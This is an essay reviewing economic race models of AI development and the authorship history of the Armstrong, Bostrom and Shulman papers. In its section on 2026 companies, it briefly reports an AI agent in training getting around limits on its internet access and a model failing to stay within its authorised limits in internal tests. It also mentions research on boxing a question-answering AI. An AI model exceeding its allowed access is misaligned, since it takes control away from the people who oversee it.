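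In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the same two economists let firms pause and resume. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold, which rises steadily. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% a year if both keep pace with the threshold. If racing carries a risk of disaster above 10% a year, both do better by keeping pace, but whether they do so depends on what each expects of the other. In equilibrium, firms race if the risk is low, may do either if it is intermediate, and hold back if it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices.

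This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 lesson, but Armstrong and colleagues considered what teams know about each other's skill, while Fudenberg and Koh considered what firms can see each other doing. A government could therefore reasonably want laboratories to report their training runs but keep their relative progress secret, though in practice the reports would reveal a good deal about that progress.

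### Enmity and the team that is behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states whose technical knowledge grows partly by chance. In each period a state can wait and learn more, or use the technology now in a safer or a more powerful version. In this model, higher enmity never reduces the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that states choose the same or lower safety when enmity is higher, whatever they know about each other.

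In the 2013 model, the race is most dangerous when the gap between the two strongest teams is small and known. Stafford and colleagues found that this holds when enmity is moderate or the state behind is too weak to win even by taking risks. But if enmity is high and the weaker state is fairly capable, it takes risks while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. They compared this with runners near the end of a race, where those most tempted to take a short cut can't win honestly but aren't hopelessly behind.

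Judging by its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment that supports part of this account.

### The number of teams

In the 2013 model, extra teams raise the risk except when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, or when everyone already chooses complete safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

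They also found that, above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though building AGI (artificial general intelligence) has a negative expected value. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Winning then has an expected value of 40 − 60 = −20. A firm that stays out while others race still faces the catastrophe, so it expects −60. If five firms race with equal chances of winning, each expects 40/5 − 60 = −52. Each firm therefore does slightly better by joining, although all would prefer that nobody raced.

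In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories race from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If all three limited the share of computing power they put into research, it would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The numbers therefore illustrate how large the effect of a limit could be and aren't a forecast.

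Adding laboratories makes each one race harder in this model if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, the others may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Gan's most surprising result is that laboratories slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their discoveries immediately. In the 2013 model, teams with equal and publicly known capabilities take no precautions. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model can still get ahead by cutting its precautions, while in Gan's ideal case a laboratory's rivals immediately share anything it gains by going faster. Gan says that real publication falls short of this because it comes late and companies keep some discoveries secret.

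### What safety costs

Like Brundage, a reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* thought that an AI may have to be safe in some respects to be useful.

The 2013 model can account for precautions that help a product work by assuming that safety up to a certain level doesn't slow a team down. Take two completely hostile teams with µ = 1 that know neither their own capability nor each other's. In the original equilibrium, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow them down, nothing changes, because they were already going beyond it. If the first 0.7 doesn't slow them down, both choose 0.7 and the risk falls from 50% to 30%. So these precautions reduce the risk only if they go further than the teams would have gone anyway. They matter more in close races where every team's capability is known, because teams in the original model then choose no safety at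 all.

Safety improvements can also tempt states to take more risk. Stafford and colleagues found that making a powerful version of a technology safer can lead a state to use it when it would otherwise have chosen a weaker one or waited. This can raise the overall risk, at least until the powerful version becomes quite safe. The problem is smaller between bitter enemies, who need less encouragement to use the dangerous version.

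### Who suffers the disaster

The 2013 model's assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that everyone shares it, also affects how careful the teams are.

A team that loses the race may already have run dangerous tests, so Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed the loser's precautions, as well as the winner's, to affect the risk. In the two-team example above, if both count equally, each team's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. Each team takes fewer precautions because part of the benefit goes to a rival it wants to beat.

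An accident might also harm only the team that caused it, leaving the other team to finish its own AI. In the same example, each team then raises its safety level to about 0.78, because a winner that causes an accident gives its rival another chance to win. So the 2013 assumption of a shared disaster makes the race considerably more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, beyond a certain point, making a shared catastrophe worse doesn't deter anyone, but making a developer liable for its own accidents does. If a rival is about to launch an equally dangerous system, holding back doesn't reduce the danger, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice.

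In some experimental race games, an accident harms only the company that causes it. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe company moves 1.5 steps per round and a safe one moves 1 step. At the end, an unsafe company may lose everything it has earned, but its rival doesn't. How people or AI systems play such a game is therefore weak evidence about races in which everybody shares the disaster.

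Disasters may also be worse for some participants than for others. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state that minds a disaster less takes fewer precautions, and a careful state racing against it becomes less careful too.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that teams calculate an equilibrium and uses an evolutionary model in which they copy whichever behaviour has been successful. Unsafe development spreads against the common interest only for certain combinations of risk and time to the finish, whether accidents are personal or collective. Outside those combinations, regulation can be unnecessary or even harmful.

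### Whether talk of a race encourages one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. They said that talk of winners and losers makes governments feel insecure, discourages them from working together on safety, and gives them an excuse to cut corners. They preferred to describe AI as a shared project for the global good.

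The 2013 model supports this worry. If two teams with µ = 1 know nothing about capabilities, race talk that raised their enmity from 0.5 to 1 would raise the risk from zero to 50%. Trust matters in the same way in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms always race until disaster strikes if they are nearly sure their rival will never stop. People do use the race as a reason to continue. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher writes that when students learn about the risk of extinction and ask why anyone is still building the technology, the usual answer is that it is an arms race.

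A defender of the model can reply that the incentives exist whatever people call them. Investors and governments reward whoever is ahead, and firms that never discuss the problem can't agree to solve it. People can also write about a race to argue against it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that racing is in nobody's interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe and the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. These replies defend careful analysis better than slogans. A policymaker who remembers only the title "Racing to the Precipice" may conclude that the other side is racing and miss the paper's advice to build trust.

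### Companies in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more powerful systems. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. This closely resembles the 2013 model's equilibrium with public information, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. But the model doesn't explain why Anthropic made the pledge, unless it once expected a bigger lead or less hostile competition.

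The model can also show how such a pledge affects the risk and the teams' payoffs. If one of the two completely hostile teams in the µ = 1 example commits to complete safety, and neither team knows who is more capable, the other's best response is to raise its own safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82. The risk falls from 50% to 12%, and the pledging team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If capabilities are public, the pledge can leave the team that makes it much worse off. A leader that is 0.4 ahead and commits to complete safety is certain to lose to a rival with a safety level just under 0.6. The risk falls from 60% to 40%, but the leader's payoff falls from 0.4 to zero.

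Later models differ in a similar way. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors say in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. Gan found that rivals slow down only partly, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

The pauses of 2026 are harder to fit to the 2013 model. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned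 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

In a simple reading of the model, close rivals cut precautions until they take none, so this reading doesn't predict that a company would hold back a finished product in a close race. The version with private accidents fits the pauses better, because these companies' own systems had misbehaved and a release that went wrong would have damaged its maker more than its competitors. The pauses were also short. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, whereas a common rule adds 51 months in Gan's scenario. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much longer they would have waited without competition, so the pauses don't show that racing had no effect on safety.

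The companies' public statements are weak evidence either way. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

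Racing teams in the 2013 model can gain from a binding agreement, so they might well ask for one. But companies might also ask for rules to keep out new competitors, as some critics of the proposals suspect. Most of the letter's signatories don't run AI companies, so the model does little to explain why they signed.

On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties or speed limit, and argues that it won't slow the race. In the 2013 model, safety and speed are a single choice, so an audit that enforced a high safety level would be enough. Gan treats them as separate choices. Even if every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the risk in that scenario would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

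## What joint authorship added to each argument

The race model is the last stage of an argument that Shulman began alone in 2009. There are also blog posts, slides, abstracts and lists of planned work related to the other papers. Comparing these with the published papers shows what changed when Shulman wrote with Sandberg, Armstrong or Bostrom, but seldom who made the change. None of the four seems to have published an account of who wrote which part.

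The order of the names is a small clue to who did most of the work, because academics often list authors alphabetically and, when they don't, usually put the main contributor first. Shulman's name comes before Sandberg's in 2010, Armstrong's in 2011 and Bostrom's in 2012, each time out of alphabetical order. "Racing to the Precipice" lists Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman alphabetically, so the order doesn't show whether Armstrong led it. Later lists are less reliable. The Future of Humanity Institute's online record of the Munich talk (2015) puts Sandberg first, although the proceedings put Shulman first.

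### Software

In a debate two years before Munich, Shulman wrote a guest post imagining a project that had built the first working emulation of a human brain. The project could copy its best researchers, have the copies improve the emulation software, and pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky argued in the same debate that a young AI might jump ahead by taking over existing computing power.

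Besides the brain emulation roadmap, Sandberg had written an overview of mathematical models of the singularity, which Shulman and Armstrong cited in 2011 for the variety of formal models available. *Why early singularities are softer* proposes speeding up brain emulation, which is the part of the Munich argument closest to his earlier interests. The proposal plausibly came from him, but that is a guess, since Shulman was also writing about emulation.

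Neither man's known earlier work contains the main claim of the 2010 paper, that the date of the breakthrough and its abruptness are linked. Shulman's post explained why copying would make a transition fast. The 2010 paper added a reason why it would be faster in some scenarios than in others.

In 2010, before the talk, the Singularity Institute asked donors to support a list of papers that included "Software Minds and Endogenous Growth". (Economists call growth endogenous when it comes from research and investment within the economy.) In the 2011 online discussion *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a reader complained that the promised papers hadn't appeared. Shulman replied that "Software Minds" had led to a paper at the 2010 conference, almost certainly the one with Sandberg, which they were still developing. The planned title is about growth in general, so the narrower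 question of what happens if software is the bottleneck probably came later.

Sandberg had promised a full paper in October 2010, but the eight pages in the proceedings seem to be the last published version. Shulman and Sandberg also wrote a second paper, on brain emulation and AI. They presented it at FHI, at San Diego State University and at a workshop on the future of AI, then submitted it to the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* for a special issue on Chalmers's article. It doesn't seem to have come out either, though the journal did print Shulman's article with Bostrom.

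The Singularity Institute kept using the idea without Sandberg. In January 2011 Salamon wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, and that there might therefore be enough hardware to run the first AIs at far more than human speed. She could have got this from the Munich paper, or she and Shulman could both have got it from conversations at the institute.

### From arms control to a race model

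Shulman's 2009 abstract did not list the differences between AI and nuclear weapons or mention a model. By 2011, he and Armstrong had written an abstract that gave three differences and outlined a model. It probably also began on the list for donors, since Shulman reported that a planned paper, "Collective Action Problems and AI Risk," had led to a submission to *Singularity Hypotheses*, the book for which he and Armstrong wrote their abstract.

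The abstract already showed Oxford's influence before Bostrom became an author. Bostrom or Sandberg wrote six of its 26 references, and its last section, on ethics, relies heavily on them. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill billions of people and still leave survivors to rebuild, while AIs that killed billions probably wouldn't leave any. The AIs would outlive humanity, but they might lack much of what makes life valuable, such as individual identity, play, love and happiness. The 2013 model leaves all of this out and assigns every disaster a value of 0.

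Shulman and Armstrong said the risk in their model would depend on four things, and the 2013 model has a counterpart for each.

| Promised in 2011 | Counterpart in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Number of competitors | n, the number of teams |
| Size of the random noise in development times | µ, the range from which each team's capability comes |
| Exchange rate between risk and development speed | Fixed at one for one, since the score is c − s |
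| Strength of the preference for developing safe AI first | e, the enmity between teams |

The safety level s isn't on the 2011 list because it is the teams' choice, not a condition they face. And the exchange rate hasn't really disappeared. Suppose that random differences between teams can be as large as N, and that a team loses k units of speed by being completely safe. Its speed is then

N × u − k × s

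where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Dividing everything by k doesn't change who finishes first, and leaves (N/k) × u − s. This is the 2013 score, with µ = N/k. Two of the four quantities therefore became one, because only their ratio matters. If both noise and the cost of safety double, the risk stays the same.

The match between noise and capability is less close, because a team can know its own skill beforehand but nobody can know the noise in development times. When no team knows any capability, the 2013 model treats capability exactly like noise. Once the teams learn their capabilities, no noise is left, and the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues later relaxed this assumption, in a sense restoring something that Shulman and Armstrong had planned in 2011.

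The three information cases are the main addition. Information isn't among the four things on the 2011 list, but it produces the 2013 paper's most surprising result. Armstrong and colleagues called this result an information hazard, citing a paper Bostrom had published in 2011. The citation is the best evidence that Bostrom made a specific contribution, but it isn't conclusive. Armstrong, a mathematician by training, could have found the result by solving the model and then noticed that it fitted his director's idea.

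The 2013 model leaves out a danger described in the 2011 abstract, that the states most optimistic about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead. In the model, every team knows exactly how risky its own AI is. The effect can easily be added by letting one team overestimate its chance of building a safe AI. If two completely hostile teams (µ = 1) have no information about capability and one overestimates that chance by 20 percentage points, the optimistic team chooses a safety level of about 0.40 in equilibrium and its rival about 0.47, instead of the usual 0.5. The optimistic team wins 56% of the time, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 57%.

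An idea close to the race model's central one was circulating around the Singularity Institute in 2011. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* describes a workshop there in which participants proposed that a researcher chosen at random would have the key insight, and that humanity would survive if that researcher took safety seriously. Another participant objected that competition would favour reckless or self-deceived projects, so assuming a random choice made the future look too safe. The race model accounts for this objection. If µ is 1, a team with a safety level of 0.5 beats a completely safe team 87.5% of the time, rather than the 50% that random choice would give. The objector also thought it would matter how long the leading project could expect to stay ahead, and the gap Δ plays this role in the model under public information.

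The competitors changed too, from states to "teams". A reader had commented under the 2011 abstract that a race between companies also deserved attention, and the 2013 model applies to both companies and states. The 2013 report drops the nuclear history, the military value of a lead, and the problems of verification and enforcement. None of its seven references is about arms control, and it doesn't cite Shulman's 2009 paper or the 2011 abstract.

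The full paper promised in 2011 seems never to have appeared, and *Singularity Hypotheses* came out in 2012 without it. "Racing to the Precipice" replaced only the missing paper's fifth section, so the comparison with nuclear weapons was published mostly as a summary.

### Slides and article on evolution

Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, are the best evidence of what he could do alone. They bear only his name and the Singularity Institute's, and they already contain the selection effect, the hard steps, the examples of clever octopuses and crows, and the contrast between SSA and SIA.

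The slides are undated. The institute's name puts them before January 2013, and the works they cite, all from 2005 or earlier, don't narrow the date much. In the article, Shulman and Bostrom thanked audiences at the Australian National University and at the 2010 conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, so at least one of them was presenting the argument in 2010. The slides may come from one of those talks. In his 2011 progress report, Shulman listed "my piece with Bostrom" among existing papers. If he made the slides after the two had started working together, Bostrom's ideas may already be in them.

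| | Slides | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Example used for SSA and SIA | A radio show calls 1 or 100 listeners, depending on a coin | God creates 10 or 1,000 people, depending on a coin |
| Reference class | Civilisations | Several, with a proof that the choice doesn't matter under SIA |
| Hard steps in total | 0 to 7 | Fewer than eight |
| Recent hard steps | Probably at most one since the first primates | At most one since our common ancestor with chimpanzees |
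| Computing needed to repeat evolution | Not covered | 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, as published |
| Simulation argument | Not covered | Used to work out what SIA implies |

The article improves the claim about recent steps. The calculation that gave a 0.8% chance of a second hard step since our common ancestor with chimpanzees gives 7% to 11% for the period since the origin of primates, which Shulman put at 55 to 85 million years ago. The article's phrase "high confidence" therefore suits its own claim much better than it would suit the claim in the slides.

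The article also treats engineers' advantage over evolution more carefully, making it a numbered premise that needs its own evidence. The slides mention it only in a passing "if" clause.

Most of what is new in the article comes from earlier work in Oxford. The simulation argument is Bostrom's. The section on Carter draws on Bostrom's 2002 book about selection effects, as a footnote acknowledges. The costs of simulating a neuron come from the roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, and the list of ways an engineer could improve on natural selection refers to Bostrom's work on human enhancement. Shulman had read some of this work, since he quoted Bostrom's definition of SSA in his slides, so these sources don't prove who wrote each passage.

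The acknowledgements point the other way. In the evolution paper, Shulman and Bostrom thanked thirteen people. Three worked for the Singularity Institute (Louie Helm, Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon), and several others, including Christiano and James Miller, had links with it. Sandberg was the only one from FHI. The race report thanks two people, Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at FHI. Friends of the Singularity Institute apparently read the evolution paper in draft, while the race paper was finished in Oxford. This fits the order of the names and MIRI's description of the race paper as an FHI report to which Shulman had "contributed".

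More readers didn't mean fewer mistakes. None of the thirteen, nor either author, caught the wrong lower limit of 10^31 FLOPS before publication.

### Papers from one institute

Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* gives an idea of what the Singularity Institute wrote without the Future of Humanity Institute. They defended the broad claims that an intelligence explosion would probably follow human-level AI, that an uncontrolled one could destroy everything we value, and that a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. They avoided detailed stories about the future, because a story with many steps becomes improbable even if each step is probable. They also did not assume that Moore's law would continue or that hardware would determine progress in software.

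The chapter includes a version of the hardware overhang as one of several advantages of machines. The Munich paper is much narrower and examines how the overhang depends on timing. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter better explains why anyone worries about AI, while readers who already worry will learn more from Shulman and Sandberg's paper.

In their Oxford paper "Thinking Inside the Box", Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom asked whether an AI that only answers questions would be safe, and went through ways of controlling it. This question is as narrow as any in the joint papers, so narrowness can't have come only from collaboration between the institutes. Shulman's solo work is narrow too, which suggests that a paper's scope depended more on who wrote it than on where they worked.

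His paper on superorganisms is a useful test, because Oxford heard the argument first. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he gave a seminar there in January 2010 about intelligent programs that could be copied and might sacrifice themselves for a group of their relatives. In the paper that Shulman published later that year, the argument is about brain emulations in particular, but the two main conclusions are the same. Such groups could override human values, and they could also help to solve problems of global coordination. Presenting the idea in Oxford brought him no co-author and, as far as the two abstracts show, didn't change his conclusions. (He wrote "we argue" in the paper although he was its only author, so the word "we" in the 2009 paper would be no evidence for the co-author that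 some later writers have given it.)

### What went into *Superintelligence*

Bostrom used all the joint arguments in his 2014 book, though he treated them differently. The evolutionary argument is in the second chapter, with the computing estimate in its own box, and some of the wording is close to the article's. The book covers SSA and SIA much more briefly. It explains that a selection effect weakens the evidence from evolution, but doesn't show how far each assumption changes the answer, as the article does.

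The overhang appears in the chapter on how fast an intelligence explosion would go, as one of several reasons why a system might suddenly become easy to improve. In a later chapter, Bostrom concluded that faster progress in hardware is probably undesirable, an idea Sandberg had only toyed with. He was also much more doubtful than Sandberg about promoting brain emulation. Sandberg had been inclined to welcome the prospect of emulation research setting off early AI, but Bostrom worried that the resulting AI might copy parts of the brain nobody fully understood, which could make it especially hard to make safe. Bostrom, FHI's director, thus rejected much of the advice that Sandberg, his own researcher, had drawn from the joint paper.

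Bostrom's book covers the arms race argument in two places. In a chapter on whether one project could gain a decisive lead, he listed when countries acquired nuclear weapons and other strategic technologies, as Shulman and Armstrong had done for the bomb. Several chapters later he summarised the 2013 model and reproduced graphs of its results. The model therefore reached far more readers through the book than through an eight-page technical report.

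Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also discusses ideas from outside the joint papers, including Shulman's superorganisms and the question-answering AIs from "Thinking Inside the Box", so an argument didn't need co-authorship to get into the book. Co-authorship had its clearest effect on the chapter about evolution, where Bostrom could reuse text he had helped to write.

### Personal or institutional

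A sceptic could say that these papers came from four people who liked working together rather than from a partnership between two institutes. The affiliations were loose. Armstrong worked for neither institute when he and Shulman wrote the 2011 abstract. The notice for the January 2010 seminar describes Shulman as "an independent scholar supported by" the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky (2011) published notes of an interview with the institute's staff that list the salaries of its four full-time employees, and Shulman isn't one of them. The race report includes a standard notice that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily FHI's. Shulman later became a research associate of FHI, and Dwarkesh Patel introduced him by that title on his podcast years later, so changing institutions didn't end the connection.

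The Singularity Institute had its own reason to want papers like these. In February 2011, its staff told Karnofsky that Salamon and Shulman were "working on getting our group's ideas out to academia", wherever they could get published, to improve the group's prestige and its contact with other intellectuals. The staff were also looking for more prestigious affiliations. Karnofsky had told them that he saw few impressive achievements and that their existing publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance. An academic journal article written with an Oxford professor was close to what they said they wanted.

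The planned papers were part of the same effort, though a less important part than the list for donors suggests. Shulman said most donors hadn't wanted to pay for particular papers, so the money mainly went into general funds. He also admitted that the institute had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to make progress on the papers. The evolution article wasn't on the list, so the institute's plans can explain the subjects of at most two of the joint papers.

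Both groups claimed the results. FHI lists Shulman and Bostrom's evolution article among its publications, and the LessWrong post *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* presented it as an example of the Singularity Institute's recent work.

The evidence fits together best if the institutions explain why the papers exist and individual interests explain what is in them. The Singularity Institute wanted academic publications and supported someone who could write them, and Oxford had colleagues with relevant expertise and a series in which to publish a report. The arguments closely follow each person's interests: emulation for Sandberg, selection effects for Bostrom, probably the mathematics of the race for Armstrong, and all of the subjects for Shulman. If Armstrong had stayed at InhibOx, he and Shulman might well have finished a race model anyway, but it might not have included the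 result about information.
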